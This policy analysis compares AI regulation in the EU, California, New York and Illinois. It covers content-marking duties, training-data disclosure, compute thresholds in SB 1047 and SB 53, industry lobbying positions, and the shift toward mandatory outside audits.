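### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

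Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The technique must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. A separate rule requires deployers to label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. DLA Piper notes that clearly impossible scenes do not need a label, so a picture of a dragon would be exempt.

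The rules applied from August 2, 2026, but companies asked for more time to mark their output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the marking duty by six months, and the European Parliament wanted three. Industry groups argued that even six months was too short, according to the Irish law firm William Fry (2026). Negotiators settled on four months, and only for systems already on the market. Those systems had until December 2, 2026, while newer ones had to comply from August 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Content in circulation before August 2 does not need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026).

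The code of practice, which the Commission published in June 2026, explains how to comply. For images, audio and video, signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Plain text cannot hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Companies may buy the technology, or use a different technique if they can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

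| Who | California | EU, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Mark images, video and audio; offer a free verification tool (August 2026) | Mark images, video, audio and text so that tools can detect it (August 2026; December 2026 for older systems) |
| Business that uses AI | Keep the marks working in a licensed system | Visibly label deepfakes and some published text (August 2026) |
| Large platform | Let users inspect provenance data (January 2027) | No duty |
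| Site that hosts models for download | Don't knowingly offer systems that leave out the marks (January 2027) | No duty |
| Maker of cameras and phones | Offer to embed provenance data (2028) | No duty |

The code is voluntary, but signing it is attractive because signatories can rely on it in every member state, while companies that choose another method have to justify it to each national authority. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. The Commission's list did not include xAI, Amazon, Apple or Adobe, though Adobe's absence shows that not every company that didn't sign opposes marking. None of the six developers is listed as signing the section on visible labels. That section is for deployers, so the developers' customers have more reason to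 sign it.

OpenAI announced its support for the code on June 11 and asked for flexibility in applying it, because the techniques are still new. Google signed, but Massin (2026) argued in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that more regulatory complexity could hurt Europe's competitiveness and that too many overlapping labels would confuse people.

Both companies had already done most of the work, so the code added little to their costs. OpenAI's images contain C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark, the two layers the code requires. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. The code has therefore turned a private standard into something close to a legal requirement, and the companies that developed the standard had a head start. The EU's rules are also similar enough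 to California's that a company can use one marking system for images and video in both places. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes a statement by Bontcheva and the other chairs of the code's marking group that California's law helped them write their rules.

That head start gives C2PA's founders little power to raise rivals' costs. Anyone may use the standard, and attaching a record to an image adds almost nothing to the cost of making the image, so the rule is unlikely to raise prices. About half of the code's signatories are small or recent companies, which suggests that newcomers do not see the code as a barrier.

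The code's text rules don't fit the simple explanation that companies accept rules that are cheap to follow. OpenAI had kept its text watermark unreleased and backed AB 3211 only once the bill no longer covered text, yet it signed a code that requires watermarks in longer texts. Signing may have been easier because the code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified expert users, since text watermarks are less reliable. A teacher might then have no way to check a suspicious essay, so ChatGPT's users would have less reason to leave.

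### Who gets the new work

Developers can mark an image when they create it, but a platform has to deal with content that other people made with other companies' tools. The platform's cost grows with the number of uploads, even if each check costs little. In 2024, TechNet and its allies asked lawmakers to distinguish between the two situations, arguing that a platform could mark images from its own AI tools but could not yet reliably detect images from a competitor's.

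This was a fair objection to the June version of AB 3211, which required platforms to find AI content even after someone had stripped the marks. It had less force against the final version, which required platforms to display only the marks they could read. Meta had already promised in February 2024 to label images with standard AI indicators on Facebook and Instagram. But the final version also required an "unknown provenance" label on everything else. Until most cameras signed their photographs, that label would appear on many genuine family pictures.

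Open-weight developers can release a model with marking built in, but they cannot make users keep it. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned in 2024 that an early version of AB 3211 could force Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, to take down most of its generative models. The softer final text required sites to support marking "to the greatest extent possible".

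WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, wanted the EU to go further. A draft of the code had included a measure for building marks into open-weight models, and WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) urged the drafters to keep it. Without it, WITNESS argued, people who run open-weight models informally, including those who deliberately spread disinformation, would have no duty at any point. It proposed sharing the work among developers, people who modify models, and hosting sites. The final code only encourages model developers to make compliance easier for companies that build on their models. Mistral, Meta and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models, have all released open-weight models and signed the final code.

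Civil-liberties groups disagree about marking. WITNESS supports it but fears that metadata could identify the person behind a video, which could endanger someone filming police or soldiers. It asked for a rule that metadata contain no personal information by default, and warned that countries without strong privacy law might copy the code. The final text partly meets this request. It encourages signatories to keep personal information separate from the AI marks and to include it only when strictly necessary or when the user asks.

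Some people with ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voices. Disability Rights California warned that a mark on the audio could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. These objections are not about compliance costs, although a company could easily repeat them in its own interest. Until 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology.

### Why companies resist revealing training data

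Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013, which Newsom also signed in September 2024, has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must describe the sources or owners of the datasets and the number and types of data points. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law does not exempt small developers. The UK government's 2024 consultation on copyright covered both labels and training data.

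Writing the summary is cheap, probably cheaper than running a watermark detector, but it can create two risks that a watermark does not. Competitors may learn which data made a model good. Authors and publishers, who have filed many copyright suits against AI companies, may learn whom to sue and for what. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books has not admitted to breaking the law, since courts may find the use fair, but the admission leaves plaintiffs with less to prove. The summary can therefore raise the company's expected loss from lawsuits, E in the cost formula, by far more than it costs to write.

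AB 2013 also runs against existing practice, unlike marking rules. In 2020 OpenAI published a list of the main datasets behind GPT-3, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld details of the training data, citing competition and safety. AB 2013 requires it to resume disclosing this kind of information. In 2024 OpenAI voluntarily began adding C2PA metadata to its images, so a marking rule requires it to continue something it already does.

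On December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. The company argued that the law took its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and used terms that were too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them.

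The ruling suggests a weakness in the trade-secret objection. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary", which a developer can probably provide in a few broad statements, much as it can satisfy SB 53 with a weak safety plan. OpenAI and Anthropic published short summaries and did not sue. If the summaries reveal little, a company has little reason to spend money fighting the law, unless it expects regulators or courts to demand more detail later.

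xAI is also an imperfect example of a company that accepts marks on outputs and resists disclosure of inputs, since it does not appear on the Commission's list for the marking code. OpenAI fits the contrast better. It supports marking in California and Europe and keeps its training data largely private, but it has obeyed AB 2013 without going to court.

### Do labels survive reposting?

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a fake video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which attaches C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open its description to find out.

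The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported a larger test. It put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. Google and Meta failed to label some content made with their own AI tools. Both tests measured voluntary labelling, since no law in California or the EU yet required platforms to display the marks.

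The share of AI content that reaches people with a label is roughly m × r, where m is the share that comes from tools that add marks and r is the share of marked content that platforms label. If m is 70% and r is Indicator's 30%, viewers see a label on 21% of AI content. Someone who wants to deceive people will choose a tool that doesn't add marks, so m is lower for the most harmful content. If m is 20% for that content, viewers see a label on 6% of it.

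A label that few people see drives away few customers, which probably helps explain why the industry supports labelling so readily. The industry has been most comfortable with marks that users don't notice. OpenAI held back a watermark that might have lost it users, and TechNet welcomed the end of California's visible-label option.

But OpenAI also backed the final AB 3211, which would have forced platforms to show labels to millions of people. The bill would have made marks on OpenAI's images much more noticeable, and companies such as Meta and Google would have borne the expense. Either OpenAI did not expect visible labels to hurt its image business, or it thought them worth losing some customers. California's platform rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. If labels become common and developers then ask for exemptions, their earlier support will seem to have depended on nobody seeing the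 marks.

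## Capability and size thresholds: SB 1047 and SB 53

California's marking law now covers even the smallest provider of a public AI system, but two other California bills, SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025), dealt with catastrophic risk and covered only a handful of frontier developers. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which start from the same computing-power threshold. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Comparing them shows what the legislature removed and which companies then changed their positions, although other things changed that year too.

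Both bills cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and those developers have duties even if the model is harmless. Action thresholds depend instead on how dangerous the model is. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or comparable harm, while SB 53 leaves each large developer to write its own action thresholds. A company that doesn't mind being covered may still object strongly to a rule that can keep its product off the market.

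### What the coverage lines measure

The experts Newsom convened after the veto compared possible thresholds by when a developer can know whether it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Computing power does well on these criteria, while measured capability does badly even though it is closest to what lawmakers worry about.

| Line | What it captures | When the developer knows | How it ages | Who escapes |
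|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The scale of training | Before training | Better methods get the same ability from less computing | Efficient developers, and those who train on a larger model's answers |
| Training cost | The developer's means | Before training | Cheaper chips raise the size of model it takes to cross the line | Developers with cheap chips |
| Revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After each year's accounts | Growth and inflation bring in more companies | Rich startups with no sales |
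| Measured ability | Danger, if the tests are good | After training | A fixed score soon describes ordinary models | Models that do worse in tests than in use |

The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows the weakness of using computing power as a threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists it among its examples of modern frontier models, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that its base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold in both bills.

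SB 1047 combined computing power with cost. It covered a model if

N > 10²⁶ and p × N > $100 million

where N is the number of operations and p the market price of one. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a model crosses both lines at the same size. If the price halves, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $50 million and falls outside the bill, and the smallest covered run doubles to 2 × 10²⁶. SB 53 has no cost test, so the $50 million run still makes its developer a frontier developer. As chips get cheaper, SB 53 will therefore reach smaller companies than SB 1047 would have. Its revenue line only spares them the heavier duties.

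In June 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recognized that models below SB 1047's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations might one day become dangerous, and that models at the threshold might prove harmless. The most advanced models then used about a tenth of that amount, so the bill covered no existing model. The committee's solution let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, while only the legislature could change the cost threshold. Under SB 53, the state's technology department can only recommend changes.

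The March 2024 version of SB 1047 also had a capability threshold. It covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). A startup that matched such a model a few years later, at a fraction of the cost, would have had the same duties as Google. Lawmakers had dropped this test by June.

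The experts advised against thresholds based on a company's size. They warned that small companies can build risky models and that a revenue threshold may cover large companies that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, but not the first, because its heavier duties apply only to companies that meet the revenue threshold and also train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product, would be exempt from those duties even if it trained such a model.

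### SB 1047, provision by provision

Industry groups objected to the coverage rule for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), writing for a coalition of associations, objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill favored the largest existing models and models built on them, and would entrench their owners.

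Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety plan, put senior staff in charge of it, and publish a redacted copy. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) also required a test procedure and a description of when the developer would shut the model down. In its "support if amended" letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) accepted the requirement to write a plan but not state standards for the plan's content. The company had spent months drafting its own policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied that policy to a product launch. CalChamber pointed out a contradiction in an early draft of the bill, which exempted developers who could show that a model had no hazardous abilities but required them to show this before the model existed. The Assembly committee removed that exemption in June.

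The strictest provision banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or an altered version of it, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting with little supervision, and other harms of similar gravity. An early draft required developers to "refrain" from such a release, but the committee rewrote it because that word arguably required them only to try not to release the model. CalChamber objected that developers would be liable for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. Anthropic objected that the state could seek large penalties before any harm had occurred, and that officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

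SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. CalChamber said this would make open-weight releases impractical, because nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. In June the committee limited the duty to models and copies that the developer controls, which answered most of this objection. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would still have needed the ability to shut down a customer's training run.

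Amendments moved the audit rule earlier but weakened it. Under the June text, from 2028 a developer would have needed an outside auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The final text required a yearly audit from 2026 but no certificate, so an auditor could criticize a developer without delaying a release. Anthropic still worried that state rules for auditors could turn the audit into a check on matters unrelated to safety.

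A first violation could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, those limits were $100 million and $300 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, with no stated cap. Some opponents warned that developers could go to jail, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. The warning had some basis in the early drafts, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.

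The treatment of altered models mattered most to open-weight developers. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further on new data, became responsible for it only after using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the threshold for coverage. The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes, which can matter a great deal. The committee cited OpenAI's statement that its models' behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across the range of changes below the threshold.

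CalChamber wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. Meta, which had released its Llama models with open weights, argued that the bill would discourage such releases.

### The August 2024 amendments as a test

Wiener announced many amendments on August 15, 2024. Calvin describes them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have enforced the rules, and replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care". A developer might fail to give reasonable assurance however hard it tried, because that standard depends on the result. Courts already apply reasonable care, a standard for conduct, in injury cases.

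The amendments also set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so that nobody who spent less than that on computing to fine-tune a model would become a "developer" with duties. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, reaching the existing threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations already cost $30 million, so the new threshold would have exempted nobody at first. It would have made a difference only if computing became much cheaper or the state lowered the computing threshold. It protected people who alter models but did little for companies such as Meta that release them.

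The final text also defined "derivative" oddly, counting a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the cheap alterations that can remove a model's safeguards. The exclusion was probably a mistake, since the safety plan still had to address alterations of every kind. It would not have freed the original developer from responsibility, because the bill still covered harm that the original model "materially enabled".

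Anthropic's two letters allow the clearest test of what the amendments did, because the July letter listed the changes it wanted.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| No penalties before harm, except over missing or false safety plans and imminent danger | Civil penalties mostly limited to harm or imminent threats, but court orders possible earlier |
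| Make the quality of a safety plan count in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Set a fine-tuning line of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Adopted at $10 million |
| Remove the rule that developers charge all customers uniform prices | Adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | Rejected |
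| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |

Anthropic had promised its support only if lawmakers adopted every change it requested. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between its own version and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It called the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself. Its remaining concerns were mostly about requests that lawmakers had rejected. Its position therefore moved roughly as far as the text did, which is good evidence that its objections were sincere.

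OpenAI announced its opposition on the same day, after amendments had removed the agency and softened the standard, so those provisions can't have been decisive for the company. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI preferred federal rules, which no amendment by a state legislature could provide.

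Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with concerns, and neither dropped its objections after the amendments. According to ThePrint, Meta complained that the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development and deployment. Even after the amendments, open-weight developers were responsible for much of what others did with their models, which may explain why Meta still objected. Meta's opposition is easier to link to a specific provision than OpenAI's.

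The amendments also failed to satisfy some Democrats in Washington, who had no product to protect. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the bill had improved but still had substantial problems.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, wrote on August 26 that California should probably pass SB 1047. This was consistent with his signing a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Low compliance costs do not explain his support, since xAI was planning models large enough for the bill to cover and had not yet published a safety plan. The bill would have bound xAI and OpenAI equally, though Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI and might have enjoyed seeing it regulated.

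### Newsom's veto

The Assembly approved SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that its requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would impose strict standards on basic functions if a large system performed them.

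The first objection is an argument for covering more models, which most of the bill's opponents did not want. The second resembles CalChamber's complaint from June, though this does not prove CalChamber persuaded him. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

Newsom did not accept every industry argument. He rejected the claim that California has no role in national security risks from AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. OpenAI had argued the opposite five weeks earlier. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state write guardrails, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

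SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, still applies only to the largest models, and its revenue threshold narrows the heavier duties further. Its coverage also doesn't depend on how people use a model. Newsom's written reasons for the veto would therefore have given him grounds to veto SB 53 as well. The experts' report, or the removal of the harsher provisions, probably did more to change his mind than any improvement in the coverage rule.

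### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must reflect reasonable care | Must address a list of topics, be public and be followed, with no minimum standard of safety |
| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk | Report on the risks, with no ban |
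| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Altered models | Some duties extend to derivatives | No separate duties for derivatives |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Damages | Available to the attorney general | No new liability for harm |

The developer of the $1 billion model would pay at most $1 million under SB 53, a hundredth of the SB 1047 figure for a first violation. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents SB 53 as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. It also emphasizes that the bill adds no liability for harm caused by AI systems.

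The legislature narrowed SB 53 further. Early versions required outside audits from 2030, set the revenue threshold at $100 million and let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Amendments on September 5, 2025, removed the audits, raised the threshold to $500 million and took away that power. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to cases in which someone is actually hurt, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns".

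That statement bears on whether SB 53 is an example of corrosive capture, because it connects the concessions to the bill's opponents. The strongest case is the dropped audit rule. The governor's experts had emphasized independent evaluation, and the committee noted that the original rule matched their advice. Lawmakers removed a duty that followed independent advice, and their own staff gave opposition as the reason. However, the committee did not name the opponent who asked for the change, and fear of another veto may have played a part here too.

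The higher revenue line is less clear. Lawmakers raised it over the objections of CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which argued against any line based on size because small developers such as DeepSeek can also build dangerous models. The groups quoted the experts' warning in support. Their argument suits their large members, which would prefer smaller competitors to have the same duties. They also overstated the exemption, since a frontier developer below the revenue line must still publish a short report for each model and report serious incidents.

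### Who moved

| Company or association | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended" in July 2024, cautious approval in August | Endorsed in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Opposed in August 2024 | Asked in August 2025 for EU or federal commitments to count as compliance |
| Google | "Oppose unless amended" | Took part through associations such as TechNet |
| Meta | "Concerns", and lobbied against it | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed |
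| CalChamber, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed in June 2024 | "Oppose unless amended" in September 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association | Opposed in June 2024 | Opposed in September 2025 |
| BSA | "Oppose unless amended" in June 2024 | Opposed in September 2025 |

BSA appears to have hardened its position even though SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047. This is uncertain because the committee listed it as the "Business Software Association" and warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed both bills, so removing the release ban, the audit and the liability did not end their opposition.

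The associations that softened their position still called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to giving the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, and wanted the bill to say that developers had no duties for models that outsiders had substantially modified. None of these complaints was about a ban on release. Transformer reports that opponents, who had earlier focused on liability and the threat to startups, now complained mostly in private about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

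OpenAI's objection barely changed. On August 11, 2025, Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted that the company had never set out principles for a federal law and suspected that it mainly wanted fewer bills. The final SB 53 met part of OpenAI's request by allowing the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules. After Newsom signed the bill, the company welcomed it as a step towards harmonization with the federal government.

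### What the comparison can and cannot separate

The comparison fits the prediction that large developers resist rules that can hold back a release or expose them to unlimited payments. Meta and several large associations softened their positions after the legislature removed both kinds of rule. But the legislature removed the release ban, the damages and the shutdown duty together, so nobody can tell from these two bills how much each one mattered.

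Anthropic is a partial exception. In July 2024 it asked the state to hold a developer partly liable if a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. In August it warned that publishing plans without stronger incentives would let companies declare very weak ones and face only public disapproval. SB 53 largely has that weakness, apart from its modest fines, yet Anthropic endorsed it, so removing liability did not win its support. Its letter of support praised the bill for replacing "prescriptive technical mandates" with disclosure, consistent with its 2024 objections. It may also have concluded that a weak law was better than another veto.

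Anthropic's requests do not look like an attempt to burden startups. The company proposed letting the agency raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would have covered fewer companies over time. In its August letter, Anthropic did complain that some developers had no safety plan or only a vague one, and SB 1047 would have forced those competitors to catch up. That would have helped Anthropic commercially, and it would also have made the industry safer if the plans worked.

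Timing is the most obvious confounding factor in comparing the two bills. In June 2024 no model had crossed the 10²⁶-operation threshold. By September 2025 several probably had, and the leading developers, apart from Meta, had signed the EU's code of practice. SB 53 would have added less work in 2025 than it would have a year earlier. Some companies might have accepted it even if SB 1047 had never existed.

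The report from the governor's working group, which included the Stanford computer scientist and SB 1047 opponent Fei-Fei Li, gave Newsom an independent basis for signing a transparency law. It also gave companies a reason to accept that law, since they could no longer say that the state had ignored the experts. The report said little about legal liability, so Wiener had less support for putting it back in the bill.

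Hopes of federal preemption could have made companies either more or less willing to accept state laws. After the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, companies that had expected Congress to override California had more reason to seek an acceptable state law. Those that still expected a national law had more reason to wait, or to ask, as OpenAI did, for federal commitments to count toward compliance with state law. OpenAI's 2026 endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 suggests that it never objected to all state safety laws, though by then it had seen SB 53 in force and could judge how burdensome such a law was.

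## Mandatory testing and outside audits

California's legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 in September 2025. Ten months later, Illinois enacted such a requirement with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. That same month, the Massachusetts Senate passed a stricter rule, which Anthropic supports and OpenAI and Google oppose.

### From voluntary tests to government approval

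Outsiders can check an AI model in several ways. The table orders them roughly by how much control the developer gives up.

| Kind of check | Who chooses and pays the tester | What the public sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing with a government institute | The developer decides whether to take part, and the government pays its own staff | Whatever the institute and the developer choose to publish | No |
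| Required self-testing | The developer tests its own models at its own expense | Usually a summary of the results | Only if the law also bans unsafe releases |
| Audit against the developer's own plan | The developer hires and pays the auditor | Usually a summary or a redacted report | Only if the law requires a clean audit first |
| Independent evaluation | The developer usually hires and pays the evaluator | The evaluator's own findings, with redactions | Not under the Massachusetts proposal |
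| Government approval before release | An agency judges the model, and the developer usually pays for much of the testing | Depends on the law | Yes |

The order is only rough, because a law's details can matter more than the kind of check it requires. An early version of SB 1047 required an auditor's certificate before release, so that audit could have delayed a model longer than a Massachusetts evaluation could. American law requires new drugs to be approved before release, but no American law requires this of AI models in general.

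The US government has tested AI models by agreement with developers since August 2024, when the Commerce Department's US AI Safety Institute arranged access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and continued the testing. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Developers in these arrangements get free expert help and can release their models whatever the testers find.

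A safety agreement with a federal agency can help a company argue against state rules. In a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked California to count such an agreement as compliance with state law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

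### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would then rewrite it, a common practice in New York. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

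Accounts of New York's RAISE Act disagree about audits. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), states that the original Act required a yearly outside audit, which the 2026 amendments removed. Crouse (2025) also reported, in *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, that the bill the legislature passed included audits.

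Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement from the RAISE Act before they passed it, and Hochul's rewrite removed other things. The introduced version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, mentions an "audit report" in its definitions, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that it would have made large developers hire auditors. The version that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), bill S. 6953-B, contains no audit requirement. The 2026 rewrite, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, names S. 6953-B as the text it repeals, so that is the version Hochul signed.

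| | As passed in June 2025 | As rewritten in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, or a model trained on such a model's output for more than $5 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for covered models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must describe reasonable protections | Must address a list of topics |
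| Tests | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them | Public summary of risk assessments |
| Model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release | No ban |
| Outside checks | None required | None required, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator's costs | No charge to developers | Large developers share them |

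A company can stay far below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. This technique, called distillation, can give the cheap model similar abilities. The original 2025 version of the Act covered such models if their developer had already spent more than $100 million on frontier training, but the rewrite dropped this rule.

Companies became more supportive of New York's RAISE Act as its requirements were softened. In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the company had no official position but found the bill too broad, and he worried that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. That worry was overstated, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. In November, Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz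 and OpenAI's Brockman, chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, as its first target in congressional elections. After Hochul signed the bill and agreed to align it with California's law, both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

This fits the prediction that large developers resist rules that can hold back a release. The rewrite removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalty by 90%. The cut probably mattered less to the largest developers, since even $30 million is only 0.15% of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion.

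The rewrite could also be a case of corrosive capture. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the governor's proposal as a complete rewrite and mentions the influence of wealthy AI developers. Legislative leaders at first refused the proposal, then won some changes. The result clearly departs from what the legislature had passed, and company lobbying is a plausible cause. But Hochul gave her own reason for the changes, the legislature agreed to the result, and the final text closely follows an existing California law. Without letters or drafts linking a company to particular deletions, the evidence does not establish capture.

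The sponsors have since tried to restore the audit requirement. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill on third-party verification (New York State Senate, 2026). By November, supporters were promoting a broader "RAISE Act 2.0", which would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit companies' computing power (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

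### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois lawmakers announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 eight days later (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it before it passed the legislature (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

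The law follows the California and New York laws on safety plans and incident reports and adds a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety plan and made the disclosures the law requires.

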